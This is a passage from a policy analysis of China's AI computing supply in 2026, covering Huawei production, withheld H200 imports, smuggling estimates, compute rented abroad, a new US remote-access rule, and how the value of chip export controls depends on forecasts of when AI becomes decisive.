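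Prices are even better evidence. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

The same analyst says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity. SMIC's utilisation figure normally covers all its factories, most of which make mature chips, so it can't show whether advanced wafers or memory limit the supply of AI chips.

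Companies have adapted partly by using different chips for different tasks. Chinese officials have told developers to use Chinese processors for serving models and to save Nvidia's for training. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. These cards may be useful for serving models but are a poor substitute in large training runs.

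DeepSeek, Zhipu and other developers are looking at designing chips around their own models. *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen, 2026) points to the heavy upfront cost. Custom chips could do more work with each wafer and stack of memory, but their designers would still have to compete with Huawei for both.

Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate more on making models efficient, getting businesses to use AI and putting it into machines such as robots than on reaching human-level AI first. He attributes this partly to the shortage of computing power and partly to the government's own priorities, so we shouldn't treat the whole shift as an effect of the restrictions.

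So far the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, even though the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia made. The gap in models is smaller because followers can copy methods and train on the answers of stronger models, which costs much less than being first, and because Chinese companies don't depend on Huawei alone.

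### Nvidia chips, smuggling and rented computing

Chinese companies get foreign computing power in three main ways. The figures for each are in H100 equivalents so they can be compared with Huawei's output.

| Supply | Computing power, in H100s | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | About 880,000 | Depends heavily on old stocks of foreign memory |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Beijing is withholding approval for large imports |
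| Smuggled chips, total to the end of 2025 | About 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Several large operations disrupted |
| Computing rented abroad, end of 2026 | About 1 million | New American rule since mid-November |

**Licensed sales.** The H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but more and faster memory. President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and licensing in January 2026 allowed sales to proceed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By May, Washington had approved ten buyers. Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

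If all ten companies used their full allowances, the chips would outweigh a year of Huawei's production:

10 companies × 100,000 H200s = 1 million H100 equivalents, against 880,000 from Huawei in 2026

The real difference is probably larger, because the Huawei figure relies on theoretical performance. If all of Huawei's chips fall as far short of that performance as the 910C did in the DeepSeek tests McGuire cites, the company's output drops to about 660,000 and the allowances are worth one and a half times as much.

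The H200s would also be useful for the most demanding work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese developers could use chips of this generation to build training supercomputers that are as capable as American ones but cost about 50% more.

Few of these chips have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $37,000 a chip, based on the unofficial server price a year ago, that would be some 65,000 H200s. This fits the Reuters report that several big companies had received about 10,000 each, but it is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 in Hong Kong, which would imply a price of $4,000 a chip. Sales in other quarters may explain part of the difference, or the stockpile may include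 chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold, but the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and deserves some caution.

Beijing's refusal to let the chips in makes American policy harder to judge. If 600,000 H200s really are sitting in Hong Kong, the Chinese government is causing a large part of the country's shortage in late 2026, presumably to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and could reverse that choice in a week.

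**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that banned chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power at the time. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered schemes, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each seems to sell, which gives about 700,000.

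The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Public allegations alone come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, but two cases make up almost 90% of that. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them. If the missing 50,000 were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the alleged total would fall by more than a third.

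Chinese companies can also rent time on overseas chips over the internet instead of importing them. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Japan. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the deal provides the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. Such deals were generally legal when Carnegie wrote.

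Washington changed the law in mid-November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies using data centres abroad to get round the limits on chip exports. These data centres now need an American licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that they must also identify their users, and that sellers face extra licensing for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

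The rule could matter more over the next year than anything governments do about chipmaking equipment. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is twice the computing power of the chips Huawei made in 2026. In response to the rule, at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in South-East Asia, and banks have paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Whether the effect lasts will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it can check who is using computers abroad.

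Estimates of China's total computing power are too rough to show how far these supplies have filled the gap. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents by dividing the 558,000 that companies need by an assumed 20% rate of use across the whole stock. A 40% rate would halve the total to 1.4 million. ChinaTalk also reached about 2.8 million by counting the chips supplied, which gives the estimate some support, but it stresses how uncertain that count is.

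How much equipment restrictions matter depends on whether Chinese companies can get computing power elsewhere. A ban that cuts Huawei's output by 200,000 H100 equivalents is an inconvenience while Chinese companies can rent or import a million. The lost chips are much harder to replace if Washington closes the other routes or Beijing keeps blocking imports.

### Could China pool what it has?

CSIS argued in 2025 that China doesn't need to match total American computing power, only to have enough in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 processors, as many as the largest American training runs used at the time, and might later reach 300,000 to 500,000.

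ChinaTalk's estimated total is large enough for a cluster equal to 300,000 H100s, which would take about 11% of it. Assembling the cluster would be harder than that percentage suggests, because rival companies own the chips, smuggled ones are scattered among many buyers, and engineers find it hard to combine Huawei's processors with Nvidia's in one training run. Feith, who testified to Congress in June 2026 in favour of strict controls, says leading developers also need chips to run experiments and to deploy what they have trained. A single national champion could therefore keep up in training but fall behind in experiments and deployment.

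CSIS itself expects that pooling smuggled, imported and domestically made chips will not work for China in the long run. If one leading model needs millions of processors by 2030, those sources will no longer be enough.

### Why the value of delay depends on the pace of AI

A delay of three to five years matters most if, during those years, AI gives whoever leads in it an economic or military advantage that others can't soon undo. Forecasts of when that might happen differ by decades. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming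 it arrives this century.

If Hassabis is right, new restrictions on equipment come almost too late. A machine that China bought in 2027 would have to be installed and tested before it produced wafers, and those wafers would take months more to become AI chips. Memory makers also reportedly have enough scanners in reserve to last until about 2029. Older restrictions, above all the refusal to sell China EUV machines, would still matter because they have already made Huawei's chips weaker and scarcer. A government that expected decisive AI by 2029 and wanted to hold China back would get faster results from controls on finished chips, memory and rented computing.

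If AI does not become decisive until 2050, the restrictions will probably have lost most of their effect by then. Forecasters expect large-scale Chinese production with home-built immersion scanners in the 2030s and with EUV by the mid-2040s at the latest. The chips China went without around 2030 would matter little by 2050, unless an early lead compounds, for example because better AI speeds up AI research. The harm to foreign toolmakers and the boost to Chinese ones could last longer than the restrictions' benefit.

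*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns these two cases into a general argument against the policy. It argues that chip policy is too late if powerful AI is near, and that if powerful AI is far off, the winner will be whoever puts it to the best use. The argument leaves out the dates in between, when equipment denial is worth most. If AI becomes decisive in about 2032, for example, restrictions imposed in 2027 would have had five years to hold back the large expansion that China plans for 2030, and Chinese scanners would probably only just be reaching large-scale 7 nm production. The post's author later conceded in an addendum that export controls probably would matter, even if policies to build more chip factories did not.

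This reasoning also works with probabilities instead of a single date. Suppose new restrictions would reduce China's chip output mainly between 2029 and 2034. Someone who sees a 60% chance that AI becomes decisive in those years should value the restrictions six times as highly as someone who sees a 10% chance, even if they agree on how the restrictions would affect China's equipment and chip output.
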